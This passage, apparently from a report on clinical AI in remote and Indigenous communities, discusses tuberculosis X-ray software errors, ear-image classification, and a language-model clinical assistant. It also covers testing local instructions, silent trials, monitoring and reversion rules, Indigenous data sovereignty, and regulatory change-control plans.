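Tuberculosis can leave scars and shrunken areas in the lung that show on X-rays for life, even in people who are now healthy. Among the groups Chen and colleagues reviewed, people with past tuberculosis had the most consistent excess of false alarms.

Qin and colleagues found that the product qXR, at a score of 0.5, had a specificity of 87.3% in people who had never had tuberculosis and 37.3% in those who had. The second figure comes from about 100 people, so it could be anywhere from 28.5% to 47.7%. Chen and colleagues report a similar gap for two products tested elsewhere, about 60% compared with 22–24%. *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening*, which used Kenya's 2016 national survey, also found lower specificity in people with earlier tuberculosis and in older people, whose lungs have accumulated more damage.

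The table applies the South African figures to 1,000 adults. In those figures, sensitivity is somewhat higher in people who have had tuberculosis before (86.8% against 77.2%). The table assumes that 300 of the adults have had tuberculosis before, and that 4% of those 300 and 2% of the other 700 have it now.

| | Earlier tuberculosis (300) | No earlier tuberculosis (700) |
|---|---|---|
| Have tuberculosis now | 12 | 14 |
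| Ill and flagged | 10 | 11 |
| Well and flagged | 181 | 87 |
| Share of flags that are right | 5% | 11% |

People with earlier tuberculosis are 30% of the adults and produce two-thirds of the flags. A clinic with few tests would find more cases by using them on the other group, about one per nine tests instead of one per eighteen. But this would direct care away from the people most likely to have the disease, whose true rate in this example is twice as high.

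Setting a separate threshold for people who have had tuberculosis still leaves many false alarms. To catch 90% of cases, qXR needed a threshold score of 0.14 in people without earlier tuberculosis and 0.34 in those with it. At those thresholds, specificity was 66.2% in the first group but only 33.0% in the second. The software separates scars from active disease too poorly for any threshold to give both few false alarms and few missed cases. In Uganda, separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. Chen and colleagues also cite a model that combined the X-ray score with age, sex, HIV status and earlier tuberculosis. It gained about five points of specificity at 90% sensitivity, but nobody has yet confirmed this on patients from elsewhere.

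A previous X-ray may help more, because it can show whether a shadow is an old scar or something new. Chen and colleagues suggest a separate pathway for people with earlier tuberculosis that uses old images, the patient's history or a second review. The simplest approach would be to take an X-ray at the end of every course of treatment and keep it as a baseline for comparison with later ones. An unchanged X-ray would lower the suspicion of active disease without ruling it out, so a patient with a cough, fever or weight loss would still need a sputum test.

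The labels that developers use also matter. *Accuracy of Computer-Aided Detection of Occupational Lung Disease* tested two products on 501 X-rays of former South African gold miners, many of whom had silicosis, a scarring disease caused by silica dust. One product agreed well with specialists (C statistic above 0.85). But the specialists' label for tuberculosis combined old and active disease, because the screening programme also served miners' compensation claims. Agreement with that label is useful for compensation but gives little help in deciding who is infectious now.

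#### People whose X-rays look almost normal

The software can also make the opposite error and miss tuberculosis that barely shows on an X-ray. This is a particular risk in people with HIV, which weakens the immune reaction that produces the typical shadows. In a Zambian study that Chen and colleagues cite, sensitivity was 90% in people without HIV and 82% in people with it, and specificity was 72% and 65%. At an advanced-HIV clinic in Maputo, Mozambique, the software flagged 58 of 116 people whom doctors had diagnosed with tuberculosis, although laboratory tests had confirmed only 24 of the diagnoses.

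The threshold rule helps determine whether a low score is enough to skip the sputum test in each group. Suppose finding a case of tuberculosis does 49 times as much good as an unnecessary sputum test does harm, so that testing is justified above a risk of 2%. With the Zambian figures and a prevalence of 2%, a person without HIV who gets a low score has a risk of about 0.3%, and the clinic can reasonably skip the test. In an HIV clinic where 15% have tuberculosis, a person with a low score still has a risk of nearly 5%, so the rule justifies a sputum test for everyone there, whatever the software's score.

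WHO's guidance, as Chen and colleagues describe it, fits this reasoning. People with HIV who have symptoms, are seriously ill or have advanced HIV disease should have both a molecular test and a urine test from the start. Chen and colleagues conclude that the X-ray software should never determine whether these patients are tested.

HIV is not the only reason X-ray alerts miss tuberculosis. In rural KwaZulu-Natal, almost 80% of people with confirmed tuberculosis had no symptoms, and expert radiologists read the X-rays of 19 out of 99 as normal. Some products also catch fewer cases in women (88%, against 98% in men, in one study), though the difference varies by product and place. An alert based on how severe an X-ray looks will miss some of these people at any threshold. Severity on an X-ray is also a poor measure of urgency, because a patient with advanced HIV and a nearly clear X-ray may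 be in the most danger.

#### When only one person in ten can have a test

Qin and colleagues also considered programmes that can test only 10% of people. The two best products then caught 75.2% and 70.5% of cases. In their modelled population of 9,000 people, 180 of whom were cases, such a programme would run 900 tests. With the better product, it would find about 135 cases and miss 45, and about one test in seven would be positive. Testing 900 people at random would find about 18 cases.

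This is the ranking problem of the five referral places on a larger scale. The number of tests determines the threshold, so the threshold changes whenever that number does. A false alarm in someone with scarred lungs leads to an unneeded sample, but when there are only 900 tests it also takes a test away from somebody else, and the software cannot show who that was.

#### Tuberculosis in Inuit communities

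Nunavik, the Inuit region of northern Quebec, had 116 confirmed cases of tuberculosis among 14,000 people in 2025, according to CityNews Montreal's *Ending epidemic of Tuberculosis in Quebec's Nunavik* (2026). That is about 830 per 100,000 people, one of the highest rates in the world. The article describes a study in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* that recommended investing in basic care, above all X-ray services, and involving Inuit in decisions and in coordinating health services. Software that reads X-rays can't be used in a village without an X-ray machine.

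No results appear to have been published yet on how accurate any of these products is in an Inuit community. The INQ-McGill Chair in Northern Research's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2025) describes a database of X-rays and clinical records that the doctoral student Coralie Geric was building with Nunavik's health centres to evaluate such software. Puvaqatsianirmut, a committee of Nunavik Inuit, governs the research programme, including its methods and the ownership of its data. The committee could also decide how many missed cases are acceptable.

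The South African figures are a poor guide to what the evaluation will find, because HIV, mining and the age of people with old scars all affect the scores and differ between the two regions. Nunavik also has a small population. Even if its database included everyone diagnosed in 2025, it would have fewer than the 138 cases that the toolkit's calculation requires, and none of the products that Qin and colleagues tested was licensed for children under 15. Several years of cases, or a joint study with other Inuit regions, would give a firmer answer.

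National Research Council Canada's *AI-powered TB screening and diagnosis to help underserved populations* describes a new Canadian tool for remote communities that was 98% accurate in early results. Accuracy is the share of all X-rays that a tool classifies correctly, and it means little unless we know what share of the people screened were ill. If 1% of them have tuberculosis, a program that calls everybody healthy is 99% accurate. The council notes that the tool still needs testing on real-world population data.

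### Ear images from Cherbourg

A clinic loses information when its labels have only two values, as in screening for ear disease. *Does artificial intelligence have a role in telehealth screening of ear disease* (Mothershaw, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports that severe ear conditions are almost five times as common among Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children as among other Australian children, and that one in thirty has hearing loss. The researchers used ten years of images from Cherbourg, an Aboriginal community in Queensland, where a health worker photographs children's eardrums and an ear, nose and throat specialist reviews the pictures remotely.

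An image classifier was trained to sort ear images into normal and abnormal, as a specialist had. On 1,668 images it had not seen, half of them abnormal, it correctly classified 77.5% of the abnormal ears and 80.5% of the normal ones. The results differed by condition, and some images showed more than one condition.

| Finding | Images | Classifier called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid behind the eardrum | 235 | 80% |
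| Eardrum sucked inwards | 159 | 77% |
| Grommet in place | 39 | 92% |
| Hole in the eardrum | 34 | 97% |
| Long-term infection with discharge | 14 | 79% |
| Early cholesteatoma | 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Abnormal, no condition recorded | 381 | 73% |

A cholesteatoma is a growth of skin behind the eardrum that can destroy hearing and lead to meningitis. A grommet is a small tube that a surgeon inserts to let air into the ear. The classifier labels both "abnormal", so it doesn't distinguish a child who needs an operation soon from one who has already had one.

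This may be tolerable in Cherbourg, where 12,742 images in the collection were normal and 2,456 abnormal. Of 1,000 ears in that mix, the classifier would flag about 290, and 43% of the flags would be right. In a community where 60% of ears are abnormal, it would flag about 540, and 86% would be right. Although more of the flags would be right, they would be less useful because the clinic would have 540 flagged ears and no indication of which to see first.

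A severity label would rank the abnormal images. For example, a specialist could label each image "refer soon" for a suspected cholesteatoma, "treat here" for a discharging ear, "check hearing and look again" for fluid, or "already treated" for a working grommet. The ranking rule for the five referral places could then use these labels. Developers could also use them to count the most serious errors, because missing a cholesteatoma is much worse than missing a little fluid.

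Such a label would take work, because nearly half of the abnormal test images had no condition recorded and a specialist would have to look at them again. Mothershaw and colleagues relied on one specialist's opinion of each image, but a severity scale would need two. Four images of early cholesteatoma are too few to train the classifier to recognise it or to measure how often it is missed, and pooling images from many communities is probably the only way to get enough. A photograph also cannot show how long fluid has been present or how much the child hears. The health workers in Cherbourg already test how the eardrum moves, and a severity score could combine that result with information from the child's earlier visits.

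### Language-model assistants

Researchers have tested a language-model assistant at Penda Health, a group of clinics in Nairobi, where it checks clinicians' notes and writes advice in ordinary sentences. *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) covers a July 2026 study of whether patients benefited. This is a stricter test than whether the notes improved, because an assistant can correct a diagnosis on paper even when the clinic has no medicine to treat it.

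An assistant that comments on every result outside the standard range causes the same overload as automatic alerts. If a nurse sees 40 patients a day and the assistant makes two comments on each, reading them at a minute each takes her an hour and twenty minutes. The assistant should grade comments by how soon someone needs to act, such as "before the patient leaves", "this week" and "at the next visit", and store the rest in the record, where staff can look them up. It also needs information about what the clinic can do. Referral to a kidney specialist is sound textbook advice for every patient with a creatinine of 140, but a clinic with five places a week can't refer them all.

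#### Telling a model that something is common

Because a language model uses textbook ranges by default, a clinic may want to add an instruction such as "low haemoglobin is common here". This phrase can mean at least three things, which call for different advice.

| What "common here" may mean | Example | Suitable advice |
|---|---|---|
| Many healthy people have it | Neutrophil count of 1.3 in a person with a confirmed Duffy-null blood type | No action while the count stays above the adjusted limit |
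| Many people are ill with it | Haemoglobin of 95 g/L in a one-year-old | Give iron and test again |
| The clinic already knows about it | Creatinine steady at 140 for years | Check that treatment is in place, and alert on a change |

Under the second meaning of "common", lowering the predicted risk would be a mistake. If tuberculosis is common in a community, a cough there is more likely to be caused by tuberculosis, so the prevalence correction raises the predicted risk.

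The instruction should therefore state the facts and the action instead of using the word "common". For children's haemoglobin, it might read: "About 30% of young children here are below the cut-off. Iron deficiency is the most likely cause. Treat each child below the cut-off and repeat the test within two months." For neutrophils, it should name the blood type and the adjusted limit, and tell the model to apply that limit only if the record contains the blood-type result, not to every patient from the community.

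#### Testing the instruction

Before using a local instruction, a clinic can test whether it improves a particular model's advice or leads the model to dismiss disease. The clinic could write 100 short cases with the same kinds of abnormal result, 50 where the finding is harmless and 50 where the patient needs treatment. Clinicians who know the community would agree on the right action for each case in advance. The clinic would then run every case with no local information, with "this is common here", and with the fuller instruction, repeating each run several times because a language model's answers vary.

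The two kinds of error need separate counts. The figures below are invented to show why.

| | No local information | "This is common here" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless finding, unnecessary action advised (of 50) | 40 | 15 |
| Illness, treatment not advised (of 50) | 3 | 12 |
| Right advice overall (of 100) | 57 | 73 |

The second version has a much better overall score, but it dismisses four times as many ill people. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on H and B. If missing a treatable illness is twice as bad as an unnecessary action, switching to the second version lowers total harm from 46 to 39. If it is five times as bad, switching raises the total from 55 to 75.

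Some cases should differ only in the name of the community or in whether the patient is Aboriginal, because a model may change its advice on that detail alone. Others should include a value that is dangerous for everyone, such as a very high potassium, to check that no local instruction suppresses the alert. The clinic should also show the advice to some of its nurses and record what they would do, because an assistant can pass every test of its text and still leave the patient untreated if nurses miss the one urgent comment among six other correct ones.

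## Testing a local baseline before use and watching it afterwards

Written test cases cover only the problems their writers anticipated. A local baseline also has to work on real patients, with the clinic's own machines and incomplete records, and someone must be able to stop its use.

### Writing the plan first

The plan starts with the decision that the baseline will support, such as which adults with low haemoglobin should see a doctor this week. It then gives the external health standard for each test. The plan should note where no standard exists, because reviewers will then have to rely on symptoms, repeat tests and what happens to patients later.

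Before it sees any results, the clinic should also decide how many missed illnesses it will accept and what would make it return to the standard range. After a few months with half as many alerts, staff will find it easy to explain away a missed case.

### Running the adjusted system silently

In a silent trial, a model makes predictions about current patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see the predictions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. In the silent trial, from August to December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and it flagged all 523 kidneys.

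The model performed poorly on the new children mainly because it had learned from JPEG images and theirs were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85 without any retraining on the new patients. They had first suspected differences in the patients, since the new children were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

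A remote clinic whose software flags everyone could make the same mistake, because it could also plausibly blame a difference between populations. Recalibration would not have helped in Toronto, because a score with an AUROC of 0.50 ranks people who are ill above those who are not no better than chance.

To test a local baseline, the clinic keeps using the standard system while the adjusted one runs in the background on the same results. The clinic saves both outputs, along with the date, the software version and the machine that measured the sample. If the baseline covers inflammatory markers or white cells, the trial should include at least one season of chest infections.

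Performance is still hard to estimate in small groups. Kwong and colleagues checked their final model by sex, ultrasound machine and postal code. In the postal codes that cover northern Ontario, the estimated specificity was 57%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 89%.

A successful silent trial does not show that patients benefit. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, points out that showing benefit requires a study in which clinicians see the output and researchers measure what changes. A region could introduce the system to clinics in random order and compare those using it with those still waiting.

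### Checking the patients whose classification changes

Suppose the standard range flags 600 of 1,000 results, and the local baseline removes 300 of those flags and adds none. To compare the two systems, reviewers need to check those 300 results against the health standard, using any extra test it requires, such as a measurement of iron stores. If they find an untreated illness, they should tell the patient's clinician at once, even though the silent test will then affect that patient's care.

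Avoiding an unnecessary follow-up counts as a gain of 1 point. The table shows the net gain under three possible penalties for missing an ill person.

| Ill people among the 300 | Unnecessary follow-ups avoided | A missed case costs 4 | A missed case costs 19 | A missed case costs 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | +300 | +300 | +300 |
| 3 | 297 | +285 | +240 | 0 |
| 15 | 285 | +225 | 0 | −1,200 |
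| 60 | 240 | 0 | −900 | −5,700 |

If a missed case counts as B points of harm, the change does net harm once more than 300/(1 + B) of the removed flags belonged to ill people. If B is 19, the limit is 15 people, so a baseline that was right about 94% of the flags it removed would still do more harm than good. For an illness that can kill within days, the limit may be two or three people.

The calculation assumes that staff would have acted on every flag. If they ignored half the flags at random, the gain and the loss would both halve, and the limit would not change. But if experienced nurses act mainly on flags for people who look unwell, the old flags did more good than the table shows, and the limit is lower.

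The total can also hide a bad change among good ones. In this invented example, reviewers found six ill people and sorted the 300 flags by why the baseline had removed them.

| Reason for removing the flag | Flags removed | Ill people among them |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed harmless blood type | 160 | 0 |
| New local range | 80 | 1 |
| Result close to the patient's earlier ones | 60 | 5 (8%) |
| Total | 300 | 6 (2%) |

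If each missed case subtracts 19 points, all three changes together gain 180 points. Restoring the last 60 flags raises the gain to 220 points, so the version with more alerts is better. Reviewers should repeat this comparison for groups defined by age, sex, pregnancy and existing disease.

Because of chance, finding six ill people among 300 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%. A cautious clinic with a limit of 5% would go ahead only if the whole interval lay below it, which allows at most seven ill people. If reviewers have time to check only 100 of the 300 and find nobody ill, as many as seven of the other 200 could still be ill, which is acceptable if the limit is 15 people but not if it is 3.

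A fall in alerts doesn't show that the local baseline works, because alerts also fall when a computer link fails, the clinic runs out of test kits or patients stop coming. The clinic needs to report every alert count alongside the number of results received and the number of serious illnesses missed. Both systems may have missed some of those illnesses, so a random sample of patients still needs examining.

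### Deciding in advance when to go back

*Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a September 2026 review, recommends deciding in advance what to measure, how often, who is responsible, and which results should lead to an investigation, recalibration, a return to the earlier version or retirement of the system. A monitoring plan for a local baseline could follow the same structure.

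| Event | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A value dangerous for everyone produces no alert | Any nurse | Return to the standard range that day |
| A patient dies or needs an emergency flight within 30 days of a removed flag | Senior clinician | Review within a week, and suspend that change if the flag could have led to earlier care |
| Missed serious illnesses in the region reach a preset number | Regional clinical lead | Return every clinic to the standard range |
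| The laboratory changes its analyser or its printed ranges | Laboratory contact | Run the baseline silently again |

The third rule needs data from several clinics. Suppose one clinic normally misses two serious illnesses a year and the new baseline doubles this to four. Reverting at five missed illnesses in a year would give a false alarm in about 5% of years if nothing had changed, but would detect the doubling in only 37%. Across ten such clinics, the expected number of missed illnesses rises from 20 to 40 a year. Reverting at 29 would detect that increase in 97% of years, with a false alarm in about 3% of years if nothing had changed.

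Going back is quick only if the standard system has kept running in the background.

### When the community's health changes

Some systems update their ranges automatically from recent local results, and this can hide a change in a whole community's health. Suppose women's haemoglobin in one community averages 125 g/L with a standard deviation of 12, so the bottom 2.5% are below 101.5. The table shows the share of women below three limits if the average later falls or rises by 10 g/L. The last row uses WHO's cut-off for non-pregnant women.

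| Limit | Average falls to 115 | Average stays at 125 | Average rises to 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local range, updated every year | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Original local range, 101.5 g/L | 13% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| WHO cut-off, 120 g/L | 66% | 34% | 11% |

The updated range flags the same share of people whether the community is getting sicker or healthier. The original local range flags more people as health declines, but it becomes too lax if health improves. A woman with a haemoglobin of 103 would then be nearly three standard deviations below her neighbours' average and still not be flagged. In that case, the clinic should raise the limit after another silent trial. If health worsens, the extra flags are a warning, and the clinic should not widen the range to remove them.

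Risk predictions need the same monitoring, but a small community has too few events to check them every year. If a model predicts 8 heart attacks and strokes a year, the actual number can easily fall anywhere from 3 to 14 by chance, even when the model is accurate. Pooling several years or communities gives enough events for a useful comparison. Even then, fewer events than predicted may only mean that treatment is working, not that the model overestimates risk.

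A change in measurement can look like a change in health. If nearly everyone's results jump in the same week, the likely cause is a new analyser or a change in data format, because health usually changes over months or years. Testing some stored samples on both the old and new analysers would help show whether the analyser is the cause.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) notes that updating a model can make it worse. Each recalibrated version therefore needs its own silent trial.

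### Who decides what counts as normal

Whether eye damage becomes common above an HbA1c of 6.5% is a factual question, and neither a community board nor a software company can change the answer. But how many missed cases to accept in exchange for 285 fewer unnecessary follow-ups depends on values, and the people who will live with the result have the best claim to decide. In Australia, they can often do so through an Aboriginal community-controlled health service, where the local Aboriginal community elects the board.

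Communities also claim authority over the data. Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to control data about their people and lands. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement earlier open-data principles, which describe how to make data easy to find and reuse but not who should have a say. In Australia, the Maiam nayri Wingara collective set out principles in 2018 under which Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people have the right to control data at every stage, from creation to storage. They also have the right to data that are detailed enough to be useful locally, support self-government, are accountable to them and protect their individual and group interests.

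With authority to control a local baseline, the board could approve which results go into the range, see how many ill people the reviewers found, and order a return to the standard range. If a service leaves a regional project, an analyst can recalculate a reference range without its results in an afternoon, but can't easily remove them from a trained neural network, so the agreement has to settle how withdrawal will work before training starts. Publishing local figures can also compromise privacy, because in a town of 800 people a count of three missed cancers may identify the families. The board could see its own town's figures and publish only the region's.

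The closest documented example involving AI is the tuberculosis X-ray database in Nunavik, where an Inuit committee governs the research. The project has no published results, so it is unclear what difference the committee's authority makes.

*Lessons from Indigenous virtual care* (Haque, 2026) describes a non-AI monitoring project at Goondir Health Services, a community-controlled service in rural south-west Queensland. The service gives clients a blood-pressure monitor, scales, a glucose meter and a blood-oxygen monitor, and staff review the readings with support from Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health coaches. Of 74 adults with chronic conditions, 64% were active users, with lower use among older people and in the more remote communities. Regular home readings could supply the results from ordinary days that a personal baseline most needs. Haque calls community control "the active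 ingredient", but the study had no comparison group under other management, so it can't separate the effect of community control from that of the coaches or the free devices.

A promise to respect data sovereignty is weaker evidence. Digital Health Discovery Platform's *Including Indigenous data to train AI models on dermatological diseases* describes a Canadian project that intends to follow Indigenous data-sovereignty principles. It lists two companies as partners but no community body that could refuse a use of the data.

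### Whether a separate norm excuses worse care

Critics can object that calling a result "normal for this community" makes it respectable to accept illness that a city hospital would treat. The race adjustment in American lung tests, which hid disease in some Black patients, supports this objection. A health department could also use a laxer local range to report less illness and spend less on treating it.

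A single norm can also lead to worse care, as it did for Duffy-null patients who lost access to clozapine. A separate range is justified for them because the difference is harmless and a test identifies each person it applies to. The same reasoning doesn't justify a lower haemoglobin limit for a community with widespread iron deficiency.

Another reply is to use the local range only to order the queue, as with growth charts, and to use the external standard to count illness and set budgets. This answers the worry about budgets, as long as somebody publishes both figures.

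The objection is hardest to answer when the threshold depends on what the service can afford. In the earlier referral example, the threshold rose from 5% to 17% because a false alarm meant a flight. The higher threshold may be best for a patient who would have to fly, but someone with a 10% risk would get the test in a city and not at the clinic. The clinic should therefore calculate both thresholds and record everyone who falls between them as an unmet need. If 40 people a year fall in that gap, the clinic can use that figure to argue for a visiting specialist or a machine on site. Without the record, those people would appear only as patients below the threshold.

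### What regulators allow

Regulators have usually approved medical software as a fixed product. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a January 2024 joint statement by radiology societies including the one for Australia and New Zealand, noted that no approved AI tool could be tuned locally.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now accepts predetermined change control plans, under a law passed in December 2022. The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what harm they could do, and FDA reviews the plan along with the product. Later changes that follow the plan need no new application, but a significant change outside it probably would. In the December 2024 version, which covered changes made at a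 single clinic, FDA asked manufacturers to state which local conditions would justify such a change. FDA also recommended comparing each new version of a product with both the original and the previous one, which would expose a slow decline such as the loss of skin infections from AI-drafted notes.

In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a set of shared principles that individual countries can adopt. Under these principles, manufacturers need a way to keep any change that fails its preset tests out of use.

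Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), is still working out its position. The law firm Mallesons reports that TGA acknowledged in its 2025 review of AI that its processes assume static models. TGA (2026) consulted from 10 April to 5 June on draft guidance about change control plans, and does not appear to have published a final version.

Under the draft, a plan could cover retraining within set limits and adaptations for one site or region. The TGA would want evidence that the data suit Australian patients, including their ethnicity and patterns of disease, as well as checks on subgroups and monitoring for gradual drift. It could also ask how the manufacturer would return to an earlier version. But a plan could not cover changes that "alter clinical decision logic, alarm or alert behaviour". A local baseline that removes 300 of 600 flags changes alert behaviour,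 so on a plain reading the manufacturer would have to apply for it separately. A plan might cover recalibrating risks while keeping the cut-off fixed, but that would also change who gets an alert, and the draft doesn't resolve this.

For products that rely on an overseas approval, the TGA would normally examine change plans in detail only if it selected the application for an audit. A plan that makes a weak case for First Nations patients could therefore go unread.

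Clinics have little power to make the changes themselves. Under the draft, the manufacturer remains responsible for every local adaptation. According to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022), licences can also forbid a health service from recalibrating a product, and some services have had to switch off commercial tools whose performance drifted. A service that builds its own correction for a commercial product should ask TGA first, because the correction may itself count as a medical device. *Healthcare software* (Williams, Teague and colleagues, 2026) reports that medical software is one of TGA's 12 enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027.

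### What a small remote service can do

A clinic with a few nurses can't do all of this testing and monitoring. Reading the notes behind 300 removed flags at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, not counting any extra blood tests. Local retraining is even harder. *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection* (2024) found that updating a model of infections after surgery with local data improved its predictions, but this took many patient records and a lot of labour at each hospital.

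A regional group of community-controlled services could run the silent trial, review the changed results, pool the missed cases and negotiate with the manufacturer. Before buying the software, the group should secure the right to local results and advance notice of updates, as well as a switch that restores the standard range.

The clinic could manage a shorter list of safeguards. Its board approves the local baseline's purpose and the acceptable number of missed cases. The screen shows the standard result beside the local one. Any nurse can turn the local baseline off. After each death or emergency flight, someone checks whether the baseline had removed a flag in the previous 30 days. At one such event a week and 20 minutes per check, this takes about 17 hours a year.

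If no regional group can do the rest, the clinic should keep every standard flag and use the local baseline only to order the list. Every flagged patient then stays on the list, but those at the bottom may wait a long time, so the nurse also needs to see how long each person has waited.
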